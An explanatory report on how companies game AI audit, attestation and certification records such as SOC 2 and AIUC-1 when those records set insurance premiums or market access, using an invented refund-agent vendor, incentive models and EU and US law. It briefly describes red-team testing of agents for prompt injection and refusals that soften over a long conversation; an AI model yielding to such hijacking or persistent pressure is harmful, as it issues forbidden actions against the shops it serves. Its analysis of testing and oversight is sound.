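# Gaming of AI audit and attestation records when they set access or prices

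## What is an AI audit record, and what counts as gaming it?

An AI audit record is the set of reports, test scores, findings and certificates from an audit of an AI system or the company behind it. Outsiders use these documents because they cannot inspect the company themselves. An insurer may read them during underwriting, when it decides whether to cover a customer, on what conditions and at what premium. A corporate buyer may ask for them before signing a contract, and some lawmakers want to give legal protection to developers who hold certain of these documents.

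Gaming means improving the record without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to show. Gaming ranges from lawful selection to fraud.

### What each kind of document can establish

A company's own statement is the weakest item in a record. If a company writes in an insurer's questionnaire that it tests its AI agent for data leaks every quarter, the insurer learns little beyond what the company is willing to claim. Hiring a consultant to write the answer does not make it stronger. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for this field published by two international standards bodies, classifies work by an outsider whom the company controls as "first-party", meaning the company's own. A customer who inspects a supplier is a second party. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

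An attestation is a signed statement, by the company or an outside party, that a claim about a system or its controls is true. The ISO/IEC definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, is slightly stricter because it requires the statement to be based on a decision that someone has demonstrated the requirements are met. According to a note to the definition, this assurance gives no legal guarantee by itself.

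The SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a company's security controls, is the outside attestation that software buyers know best. It has three parts, according to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022): the company's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, and an auditor's opinion with the tests behind it. Only the opinion and the tests come from outside the company. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a vendor's "SOC 2" that the audit firm read with a client. It had a description, an assertion and a list of controls, but the vendor had put it together itself, without an auditor.

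A genuine report can also cover less than a buyer expects. One example is *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) from ANS, a cloud-hosting company in Manchester. ANS wrote the description of its system, identified the risks and selected the criteria, which cover security but not other available categories, such as privacy. The auditor tested the controls that ANS had listed and concluded that they worked over the year to July 2025. It did not examine Microsoft's Azure service, which ANS relies on for cloud hosting, or the controls that ANS's customers have to run themselves. It warned that people can circumvent controls and that its conclusions might not hold in future. None of this is improper, since the SOC 2 rules let a company leave out a subcontractor's controls, but a buyer who sees only "SOC 2" on a website would not know about these limits.

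Certification is an outside body's decision that a product or organisation meets a named standard, or, in the ISO/IEC wording that IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes, a "third-party attestation". It boils a lot of evidence down to a yes. How much the yes is worth depends on the standard. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compared the main standards for AI and found that under ISO 42001, the international one, a company must test its system's reliability but has no particular score to reach. A certificate of that sort can establish that a company has a process for managing AI. It cannot establish how often the company's agent gets things wrong. Under AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, the agent has to reach set scores in standardised tests. (Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that owns AIUC-1,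 a conflict of interest they disclose.)

An audit may lead to an attestation or certificate. ISO/IEC define it as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Unlike the documents above, an audit can uncover things the company did not volunteer, if the auditor has enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of the leading AI developers to cover the whole organisation and draw on non-public information, and it proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A company that sets out to deceive could therefore still mislead even a full AI audit as auditors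 can now perform it.

Financial auditing is far older and has not closed that gap either. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in audits of company accounts, "absolute assurance is not attainable", and an auditor rarely checks whether documents are authentic. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do.

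### One company, from test to contract

Marlpit, an invented company, sells shops an AI agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. It recently added a second agent that can also issue refunds. A large department-store chain is interested in the refund agent and asks for evidence that it is safe, so Marlpit decides to seek AIUC-1 certification.

The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, and real sellers of customer-service agents have taken this route. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from one such seller, Fin, and *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), by a manager at the audit firm Schellman, describe roughly the same steps. Marlpit first names the product it wants covered. AIUC reviews its policies and technical documents, lists what is missing, and helps Marlpit fill the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent in tests, looking for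 invented answers, leaks of customer data, actions the agent should not take, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack the agent. An audit firm collects the evidence and writes the report. Marlpit can choose between Schellman, which does this work, and BSI, the British standards company, which offers an audit of operational controls for the same certificate. AIUC issues the certificate and a badge for Marlpit's website. The process takes perhaps four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts a year, provided that AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

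Suppose AIUC's testers send the refund agent 1,000 messages, each an attempt to get a refund the shop's rules forbid, and the agent pays out on 60. Marlpit then makes changes. On the retest, the agent pays out on 10, and the report lists a failure rate of 1%.

Marlpit sends the report to an insurer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use such scores in pricing, and they offer a schematic formula for the premium:

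premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The other factors adjust for the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the chance that one fault hits many policyholders at once. If everything else stayed the same, lowering the failure rate from 6% to 1% would cut the premium to a sixth. A real insurer is unlikely to apply the formula so literally, but the example shows roughly how much one number in an audit report could be worth to Marlpit.

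The store chain then signs a contract under which Marlpit must keep both the certificate and the insurance in force. These are the documents involved:

| Document | Who produces it | Who pays for it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description and policies | Marlpit | Marlpit | Audit firm, AIUC |
| Test results | AIUC | Marlpit | Audit firm, insurer, store chain |
| Audit report | Audit firm | Marlpit | AIUC, insurer, store chain |
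| Certificate and badge | AIUC | Marlpit | Insurer, store chain, other buyers |
| Insurance quote | Insurer | Marlpit, through the premium if it accepts | Marlpit, store chain |
| Sales contract | Marlpit and the store chain | Each side bears its own costs | Both sides |

Marlpit pays for almost everything here, including the documents that are supposed to hold it accountable. AIUC also has an unusual combination of roles. As Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Its founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents and so has a reason to be strict.

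### Five ways to game the record

The PCAOB standard is a useful guide to where fraud begins, though it concerns financial statements and auditors do not make legal findings. It treats fraud as an intentional act that produces a material misstatement, including falsifying records or leaving out significant information in order to deceive. Whether a particular act by Marlpit would be unlawful depends on the country, the contract and exactly what the insurer or buyer asked.

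The plainest way to game an audit record is to submit false evidence. Suppose the auditor asks for evidence that a person reviews flagged conversations every week. Nobody at Marlpit did this all spring, so a manager writes twelve weeks of review notes in an afternoon and backdates them. This is fraud, and an auditor who does not authenticate documents may well miss it.

In selective reporting, every document is real, but the company withholds some results. Marlpit runs the refund test itself on four different days, gets failure rates of 6%, 3%, 7% and 1%, and sends the insurer only the 1% result. If the insurer asked only for a recent result, this may be lawful. If the insurer asked for all results from the past year, or if Marlpit describes 1% as typical, this looks a lot like the deceptive omission that the PCAOB counts as fraud.

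Marlpit can also prepare only for what is tested. It learns that every test is a single message in English, and it builds a filter that catches messages of that kind. The score improves to 1%, but a customer who writes in Polish, or who keeps arguing, gets a forbidden refund as easily as before. (Trout and colleagues note that an AI system's refusals often hold on the first message and soften by the tenth.) Preparing only for the test is usually lawful, since nobody has made a false statement. It is also the standard example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure used as a target tends to lose its value as a measure.

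Choosing a lenient auditor requires no tampering with the evidence. One firm wants to draw its own sample of Marlpit's conversation logs and interview the support staff. Another promises to finish within a month and will accept screenshots that Marlpit picks. Marlpit hires the second firm, since AIUC-1, like SOC 2, lets vendors choose their auditors. Zeltser argues that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Choosing the lenient firm is normally lawful, but it becomes fraud if the firm agrees to sign conclusions it has not reached.

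Finally, Marlpit can narrow what the audit covers. It submits the older agent, which only tracks orders and can do little damage, but not the refund agent. It then puts the badge in its website footer, under both products. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. This is lawful as long as the report states the scope accurately, and Fin advises buyers to ask for the report rather than rely on the badge. A salesperson who tells the store chain that the refund agent is certified is misrepresenting the audit.

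### Improvement, error and gaming

A better score after an audit is not in itself a sign of gaming. Sigman's sequence deliberately puts repairs before tests, because much of the point is to get companies to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then dealt with.

Gaming differs from real improvement in what happens outside the test. Suppose Marlpit, instead of building its filter, sets a hard limit in the payment software so that no wording can get the agent past the shop's rules. The score falls to 1%, as it did with the filter, but now the Polish customer does not get the money either. Trout and colleagues similarly distinguish defences against prompt injection that give guarantees by design from those that try to recognise attacks and fail against an inventive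 attacker. They want insurers to price the difference. An insurer that sees only the 1% score cannot do that. It would need to know how the defence works, run a fresh test with messages Marlpit has not seen, or wait and count the bad refunds.

Honest error is harder to tell apart from gaming, because the record can look the same. The insurer asks on its form whether a person approves every refund above £200. Marlpit's head of operations ticks "yes", unaware that a software update in May removed the rule. According to Trout and colleagues, policyholders often answer such questionnaires wrongly, some through misunderstanding and some on purpose. The insurer sets the same mistaken premium either way. The PCAOB distinguishes fraud from error by intent, but concedes that management's intent is difficult to determine. A missing contract may be evidence of a scheme, or someone may have misfiled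 it.

A record can also be wrong without any gaming. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. If Marlpit moves its agent to a new model a week after the audit because the old one has been giving customers wrong delivery dates, the certificate is out of date, but Marlpit hasn't gamed the audit. The same switch would leave identical paperwork but count as gaming if Marlpit had the new model ready in March and held it back until the auditors had gone because it expected the new model to fail.

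## Where do audit records already affect AI insurance and market access?

A good audit record can already help an AI company buy insurance or win a customer, though so far almost entirely through private contracts. The most relevant legal duties, in the European Union and Illinois, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The idea of protecting developers who pass a licensed private check has gone no further than a pilot in Connecticut.

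### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

AIUC, the start-up whose certificate Marlpit sought, planned from the beginning to link audits to insurance. When AIUC launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a package of standards, audits and liability cover, with prices that would reflect how safe the system was. Co-founder Rune Kvist told the magazine that this financial incentive was the point. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the cover is for AI vendors and their customers, so it could protect both Marlpit and a store chain that uses its agent.

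The first company to get a policy on this basis was ElevenLabs, an $11 billion start-up that makes AI voice agents. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, and the policy covers what the agents do after customers deploy them. ElevenLabs says the certification allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite AI-specific cover for the first time. This is some evidence that a company can use a certificate to get cover it could not otherwise buy, though the claim comes from the company that bought the cover. Measuring how scores affect price would require comparing the premiums of several companies with different scores, and insurers rarely publish premiums.

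AIUC has a smaller stake in the result than its founders suggest when they say it would bear the losses. It is not a licensed insurer, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up the customers, while a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns a commission on premiums, so it earns none on an agent that never gets a policy, and it may earn more if claims are low. After a run of bad certificates, AIUC would lose income and perhaps its partners, but it would not have to pay the claims.

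The same certificate can rest on different amounts of evidence. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests, compared with the 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs. The two companies may count differently, and different products need different tests, but a buyer can't tell from identical badges how much testing each product had. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy parts of the standard's safety and society sections. He also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

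Zeltser also sees a weakness in AIUC itself deciding which firms may audit against its standard. For SOC 2, an outside body decides this, the AICPA, which is the professional association of American accountants. AIUC moved closer to that system in October 2026, when it and the AICPA announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's name will probably make buyers and insurers more willing to accept the record, but it won't necessarily make the audits stricter, since the AICPA also governs SOC 2, which has its own trouble with lenient auditors.

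AIUC-1 is voluntary, but a vendor needs it when a customer insists, and Sigman reports that large buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they evaluate suppliers. Insurance also affects market access, because carrying it is often a condition of doing business. For Marlpit, whose contract requires both the certificate and the insurance, one failed quarterly test could threaten a sale it has already made. Mindgard notes that AIUC does not publish a grace period or a procedure for correcting a failure. Mindgard advises companies to keep testing between the official rounds so that they "fail privately" and have time for repairs. This is sensible if the repairs are real, but the extra testing would also show Marlpit which messages its filter has to catch.

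### What most insurers ask

Most insurers who might have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes have never examined the agent. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to such agents as of March 2026 came from ordinary policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. If Marlpit has a general liability policy, its insurer may owe money when the refund agent makes a mistake, even though the insurer never asked about the agent or charged for covering it.

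Insurers that want to estimate how much a customer uses AI typically go by its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, since a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI can have the same revenue as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. Insurers also commonly ask about a firm's sector and customer base. Past losses, the usual guide in older kinds of insurance, don't help much yet because there are too few of them and the technology changes too fast for old losses to predict new ones.

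Suppose an insurer charges Marlpit £2 for every £1,000 of revenue, and Marlpit takes in £5 million a year. The premium is £10,000 whether the refund agent pays out on 6% of forbidden requests or on 1%, so Marlpit can't lower it by improving the agent's score, honestly or otherwise. But a worrying answer on the application form may lead the insurer to refuse cover or exclude AI from the policy.

Insurers may also worry too little about what they have not checked. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders had adequate AI risk management. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so I would not read much into the exact gap.

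Some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO 42001, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A blanket exclusion applies however safe the agent is, but it makes a good audit record more valuable, because a company that was covered only because its policy didn't mention AI must now apply to an insurer that is likely to ask about it.

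Some insurers expressly cover AI risk, but the market is small. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 products and add-ons that do so. It relies mainly on insurers' public descriptions, so it shows what they advertise, not what they would pay on a claim. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against a model's performance declining over time. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's, focuses more on invented answers and broader liability. According to Trout and colleagues, the highest limits on standalone policies are $50 million, and the products are expensive, in short supply and often narrow in coverage.

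The newer insurers differ widely in how closely they examine applicants. Mount, a start-up that sells to medium-sized and large companies, says that it scans and attacks a customer's AI deployment, fixes the weaknesses and then insures the remaining risk. Cowbell's *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance* promises customised cover in under five minutes, followed by continuous monitoring. The cover includes accidental deletion of a database by a company's own AI agent. Five minutes is enough time for an automated scan or a look at an existing certificate, but not for a new audit of an agent. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell also launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms in November 2026. Thorough testing is hardest to justify for customers of that size because it could easily cost more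 than the premium.

### The proposal to price on test results

A July 2026 paper by Trout and colleagues describes how insurers could make much more use of audit records. Its authors include staff of AIUC, insurers, brokers and AI developers, though not every author endorses every claim.

Under their plan, a certificate would first help an insurer sort applications and issue policies faster. The underwriter would then look at what the agent does. A certified agent that trades shares for a brokerage can cause far larger losses than a certified agent that summarises documents inside a law firm, even if both use the same model and safeguards. The underwriter would ask how much the agent does without human approval, who is responsible for it, what that person knows about AI, and what the company's logs of incidents and near misses contain.

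To set the price, the plan relies on two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails at the work it will actually face, which gives the insurer a substitute for the claims history it lacks. Red teaming, a deliberate effort to break the system, shows how bad a failure can get. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing a particular agent.

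Suppose, with invented figures, that Marlpit's refund agent handles 200,000 ordinary conversations a year and that a wrong refund costs £40 on average. An agent that makes a wrong refund once in 2,000 conversations has an expected loss of 100 × £40, or £4,000 a year, while one that does so once in 10,000 has an expected loss of 20 × £40, or £800. An insurer would like to charge much less to insure the second agent. But in a performance evaluation of 1,000 conversations, the worse agent has about a 61% chance of making no errors, and the better one about a 90% chance. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about which of the two agents Marlpit has, even when nobody is gaming the test. It is weaker still if Marlpit can repeat the evaluation and submit only the best run.

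Trout and colleagues also propose discounts for better safeguards, citing reductions of up to 25% from cyber insurers and about 40% from nuclear insurers as a guide to their size. They want insurers to charge meaningfully less when a company gives its testers deeper access. They suggest two rounds of auditing, with time for repairs in between. A company that left the problems unfixed would face a different premium or lose its cover at renewal.

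The record could also count against a company. In cyber insurance, insurers can already dispute a claim if a certificate has lapsed or was misrepresented, and Trout and colleagues expect AI standards to work the same way. Marlpit might save money with a flattering report, but after an expensive failure the insurer could compare the report with the agent's logs. This risk should discourage false statements, though it would do less to discourage a true but selective report unless the insurer had asked for the missing results.

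Trout and colleagues warn that if underwriters choose badly, an insurer will end up with risky customers who know they are getting a bargain, and they want standards to require evidence robust enough to expose attempts to game them. But they also recommend rewarding policyholders who share summary scores, which leave out the details an insurer would need to spot a narrow test or a discarded run. Part of their answer is that insurers, unlike auditors, lose money when the record is wrong. This is a good reason to expect insurers to take more care than an audit firm on a fixed fee, but it applies less well to an intermediary such as AIUC, which earns commission while another company pays the claims.

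### Gallagher Re's doubts about benchmarks

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, had published a more sceptical report in June 2026, prompted by Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected partners. Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, asked what it would mean for insurers if the people they rely on to evaluate models could not access the most capable ones.

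His objection to current benchmarks also applies to freely available models. Benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together, as Mixides (2026) reported in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*. High scores are also too close together to separate good risks from bad. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites, among other examples, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score of about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test.

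Gallagher Re also warns that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises the scores without making the models more reliable in use. This resembles Marlpit's filter for English messages, but here the model's developer inflates the score. Marlpit might buy such a model and pass the score on to its insurer in good faith.

Trout and colleagues would accept much of this, since they too prefer tests of the deployed agent to general benchmarks. Such tests also avoid some of the access problem, because a tester can send messages to Marlpit's agent without special access to the underlying model. But they cannot show whether a fault in that model would affect hundreds of other policyholders on the same day. This gap is serious because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Insurers currently deal with it by keeping coverage limits low and excluding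 failures that begin with the model provider.

Testing also costs money. Risk & Insurance reports that running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is small compared with a $50 million policy, but it would be half the premium of a small firm paying $10,000. If insurers cannot get good independent evaluations, Gallagher Re expects them to respond to the uncertainty with higher premiums, narrower cover or both. Careful developers would then still pay for risks they had already removed.

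The pricing plan offers a discount for good scores, but it still lacks evidence that agents with better scores go on to cause smaller losses. Trout and colleagues expect the first, labour-intensive years of auditing to show which tests predict claims and which safeguards reduce them.

### Permission to sell in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes permission to sell some AI systems depend on a record. Before a company puts a "high-risk" system on the EU market, it must complete a conformity assessment. This is a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

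For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, the company assesses itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE mark. If Marlpit built an agent to screen job applicants, it could do all of this without an outside auditor. Its refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

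The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which a company may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. The company generally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The main exception is for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, where a public authority acts as the notified body. AI that forms a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's assessment, which often involves a notified body too.

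A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. That should catch some cases where a company passes with one model and then sells another, although under self-assessment the company is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since that month, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mindgard, an AIUC-1 certificate will not prove compliance with them, though some of the same evidence may be useful for both certification and compliance.

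### Audits and legal protection in the United States

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require this. Because the audit is mandatory, a developer cannot escape scrutiny by giving up a discount. The law is not aimed at small companies like Marlpit, which builds on other companies' models.

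Another approach would reward developers who volunteer to have their AI products checked. Governments would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do the checking, and could revoke their licences. As Trout and colleagues describe the proposal, if a product passed, its developer would be legally presumed to have taken proper care. Developers would normally choose their own verifiers, which has drawn much of the criticism.

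The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified the model, but the bill failed. Connecticut has a pilot program for independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress and will not impose duties on developers or protect them unless it becomes law. Anyone relying on the Connecticut pilot or the FRONTIER Act should check the current text, especially on who selects the verifier and how passing would affect a court case.

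Without a law of this kind, a certificate offers limited protection. American courts weigh the cost of further precautions against their benefit when deciding whether a company was negligent, and Trout and colleagues say that certification will almost never settle the matter by itself. The documents behind the certificate may still help the company show what precautions it took. Trout and colleagues also worry about lawmakers giving legal force to a standard too early, because it might prove easy to game or have little connection with risk.

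Some laws also require companies to report what goes wrong after release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, as *The Paypers* reported in November 2026. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An insurer could in principle compare such reports with a developer's audit record, but Trout and colleagues note that much of the EU information will go only to the authorities. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, which is a reason not to leave disclosure to insurers alone.

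| Record | Reward | Who chooses or pays the auditor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate and report | Access to AI insurance; acceptance by some buyers | Vendor pays, and chooses from firms AIUC has approved | Voluntary, in use |
| Insurer's own tests, as at Mount | Cover for the remaining risk | Insurer does the testing | Voluntary, in use |
| Application form | Cover, often at a price based on revenue | No auditor | Common practice |
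| Test scores, under the plan by Trout and colleagues | Lower premium, quicker decision | Policyholder or insurer | Proposal |
| EU self-assessment | Permission to sell | No outside auditor | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU notified-body assessment | Permission to sell | Company generally chooses and pays | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois annual audit | Compliance with a legal duty | Law requires an independent auditor | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
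| IVO check | Presumption of proper care, in the general proposal | Developer normally chooses | California's bill failed; Connecticut has a pilot, whose terms may differ |

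## Why would a company improve the record instead of the system?

A company has a reason to improve its record instead of its system when an hour spent on the record earns more than an hour spent on the system. Economists studied this choice long before AI, mostly in workplaces where an employer pays for the work it can measure and hopes to get the work it can't measure as well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard model. One of their main examples is a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers then work harder on the basic skills the test covers, but may take the extra hours from writing, speaking and creative thinking, which it does not cover. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines. A reward therefore affects what people work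 on as well as how hard they work. A footnote describes a cruder response, in which a South Carolina teacher in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the model, the best size of the reward depends on how much unmeasured work the measured work pushes out. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and leaving aside an adjustment for noisy measurement, it comes to:

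reward = value of the extra measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth $50 to the school and displaces half an hour of untested teaching worth $80 an hour. The best reward is $10, which is the $50 gain minus the $40 of lost teaching. If the extra hour displaces a full hour of untested teaching, the same calculation gives −$30, and the school should not reward test scores.

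Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but not care or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's focus away from the work that is hard to measure. They prove that a fixed price can be the best contract if the unmeasured work is essential and the builder will do some of it without a bonus. By the same logic, an insurer may have a good reason to price on revenue alone, since Marlpit then can't lower its premium by gaming a score.

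### When record work pays better

Safety work and record work can both raise a company's audit score. Suppose an hour of safety work at Marlpit adds 1 point to its score and avoids $10,000 of the company's own losses. An hour of record work, such as tuning the agent to the auditor's known test messages, adds 1.5 points and avoids no losses. Each point earns Marlpit *w* dollars through a lower premium or extra sales. An hour of safety work is then worth *w* + $10,000, and an hour of record work is worth 1.5*w*, so record work pays better when *w* is above $20,000.

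| Reward per point | One hour of safety work | One hour of record work | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Safety work |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | Record work |

Suppose Marlpit has ten hours to spend. At a reward of $10,000 a point, it spends them all on safety, gains 10 points and avoids $100,000 of losses. If the insurer triples the reward to $30,000 a point, Marlpit spends all ten hours on the record instead and gains 15 points, but it avoids no losses because the agent is no safer. In practice the change would be less abrupt, since Marlpit would run out of easy record work and go back to safety for some of its hours.

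The $10,000 covers only Marlpit's own losses. An hour of safety work might save the shops that use the agent another $50,000, but Marlpit doesn't count that saving unless a contract or a court makes it pay for their losses.

Insurance can make the problem worse through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. If Marlpit's policy covers $6,000 of every $10,000 in losses, an hour of safety work saves Marlpit only $4,000, and record work is worth more once *w* is above $8,000. At $10,000 a point, Marlpit would switch from safety work to record work. A possible penalty has the opposite effect. If, in the original example without insurance, each hour of record work carries a 10% risk of a $50,000 penalty, its expected value falls by $5,000 and the threshold rises from $20,000 to $30,000.

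All of this assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. If Marlpit has engineers for safety and a separate compliance team for the record, and can expand both, a larger reward leads it to do more of both kinds of work. Suppose that in each team the first hour costs $1,000, the second $2,000, and so on, and that each team keeps working until another hour would cost more than it earns. At $10,000 a point, Marlpit buys 20 hours of safety work and 15 of record work. At $30,000, it buys 40 and 45. The agent gets safer, but the score exaggerates the improvement because safety work doubles while the points gained rise from 42.5 to 107.5.

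Sometimes one kind of work makes the other easier. If Marlpit builds better logs of its agent's refunds, its engineers can find mistakes faster and its compliance team has evidence to give the auditor. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a larger reward is justified when tasks help each other like this. At a small start-up, the same three engineers may repair the agent and answer the auditor's questions. That is closer to the ten-hour example, so a large discount is more likely to backfire there than at a company with a compliance department.

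### How a company can comply and still do too little

A vendor can also end up with a good record and an unsafe product without falsifying or selecting anything. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, July 2026) models this as "proxy compliance", in which a vendor meets the visible requirement and stops there, doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

The vendor first chooses how much auditability and mitigation to provide. Auditability is how easily outsiders can check the product, for example through access to logs or a right to run tests. Mitigation is the work that makes harm less likely. Both cost money, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The customer then buys if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certificate that its purchasing department requires.

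After buying, the customer decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worth paying for because the customer can use evidence of harm to recover some of its losses, for instance by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. But once a store chain has built its returns desk around Marlpit's agent, leaving is expensive and the threat is weak. In the model, a switching cost of *s* divides the share of losses the customer can recover by 1 + *s*. At a switching cost of 9, evidence is worth a tenth as much as it would be if the customer could leave freely, so the customer monitors less.

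Harm then happens or does not. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence, which is more likely with greater auditability and closer monitoring:

chance of evidence = 1 − e^−(auditability + monitoring)

Burnat and Davidson use this version in their numerical example, where the floor for auditability is 0.2. If the customer does not monitor at all, the chance of evidence is about 18%.

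The vendor anticipates all this and provides auditability only up to the floor, because more would win no extra sales, cost money and make a penalty more likely. It adds mitigation until the next step would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Part of that saving is indirect, since a customer with a safer product monitors less and so finds less evidence. When evidence is scarce, expected penalties are small, so the vendor adds less mitigation.

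In the example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and preventing the harm entirely is best for society. Independent audit exposure in the table is the extra risk of a penalty from auditors whose access the vendor does not control.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit exposure | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer locked in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 37% |
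| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The audit alone eliminates the harm in the last row, although that row combines it with easier switching. Burnat and Davidson calculate that independent audit exposure of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm in this example, however locked in the customer is. Easier switching alone is not enough, because solving their equations with no switching cost still leaves a 21% chance of harm.

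They compare four remedies. The first is independent audit rights, which they call the strongest single measure in the model. These work only if the auditor has real access and somebody acts on the findings, so a ceremonial audit adds almost nothing. The second is portability, which makes it easier to move to another vendor, for example through compatible interfaces and exportable data. It gives the customer more reason to monitor, so it helps most where the customer suffers much of the harm and has good tools for detecting it.

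Mandatory incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that does not depend on the vendor's cooperation. Its effect depends on the penalties and on how many incidents reach the regulator in usable form, so it does little if companies can easily ignore it.

The fourth remedy is outcome-linked liability, which makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, whether or not its own records would have revealed the problem. The vendor can then no longer avoid that payment by withholding logs. In the earlier example, liability raises the $10,000 that Marlpit saves from an hour of safety work without changing the value of record work.

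Current liability law does not go this far. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, and even that proposal based liability on fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software without requiring proof of fault, but the person harmed must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Marlpit's logs could be important evidence for all three, so its control over them would still matter.

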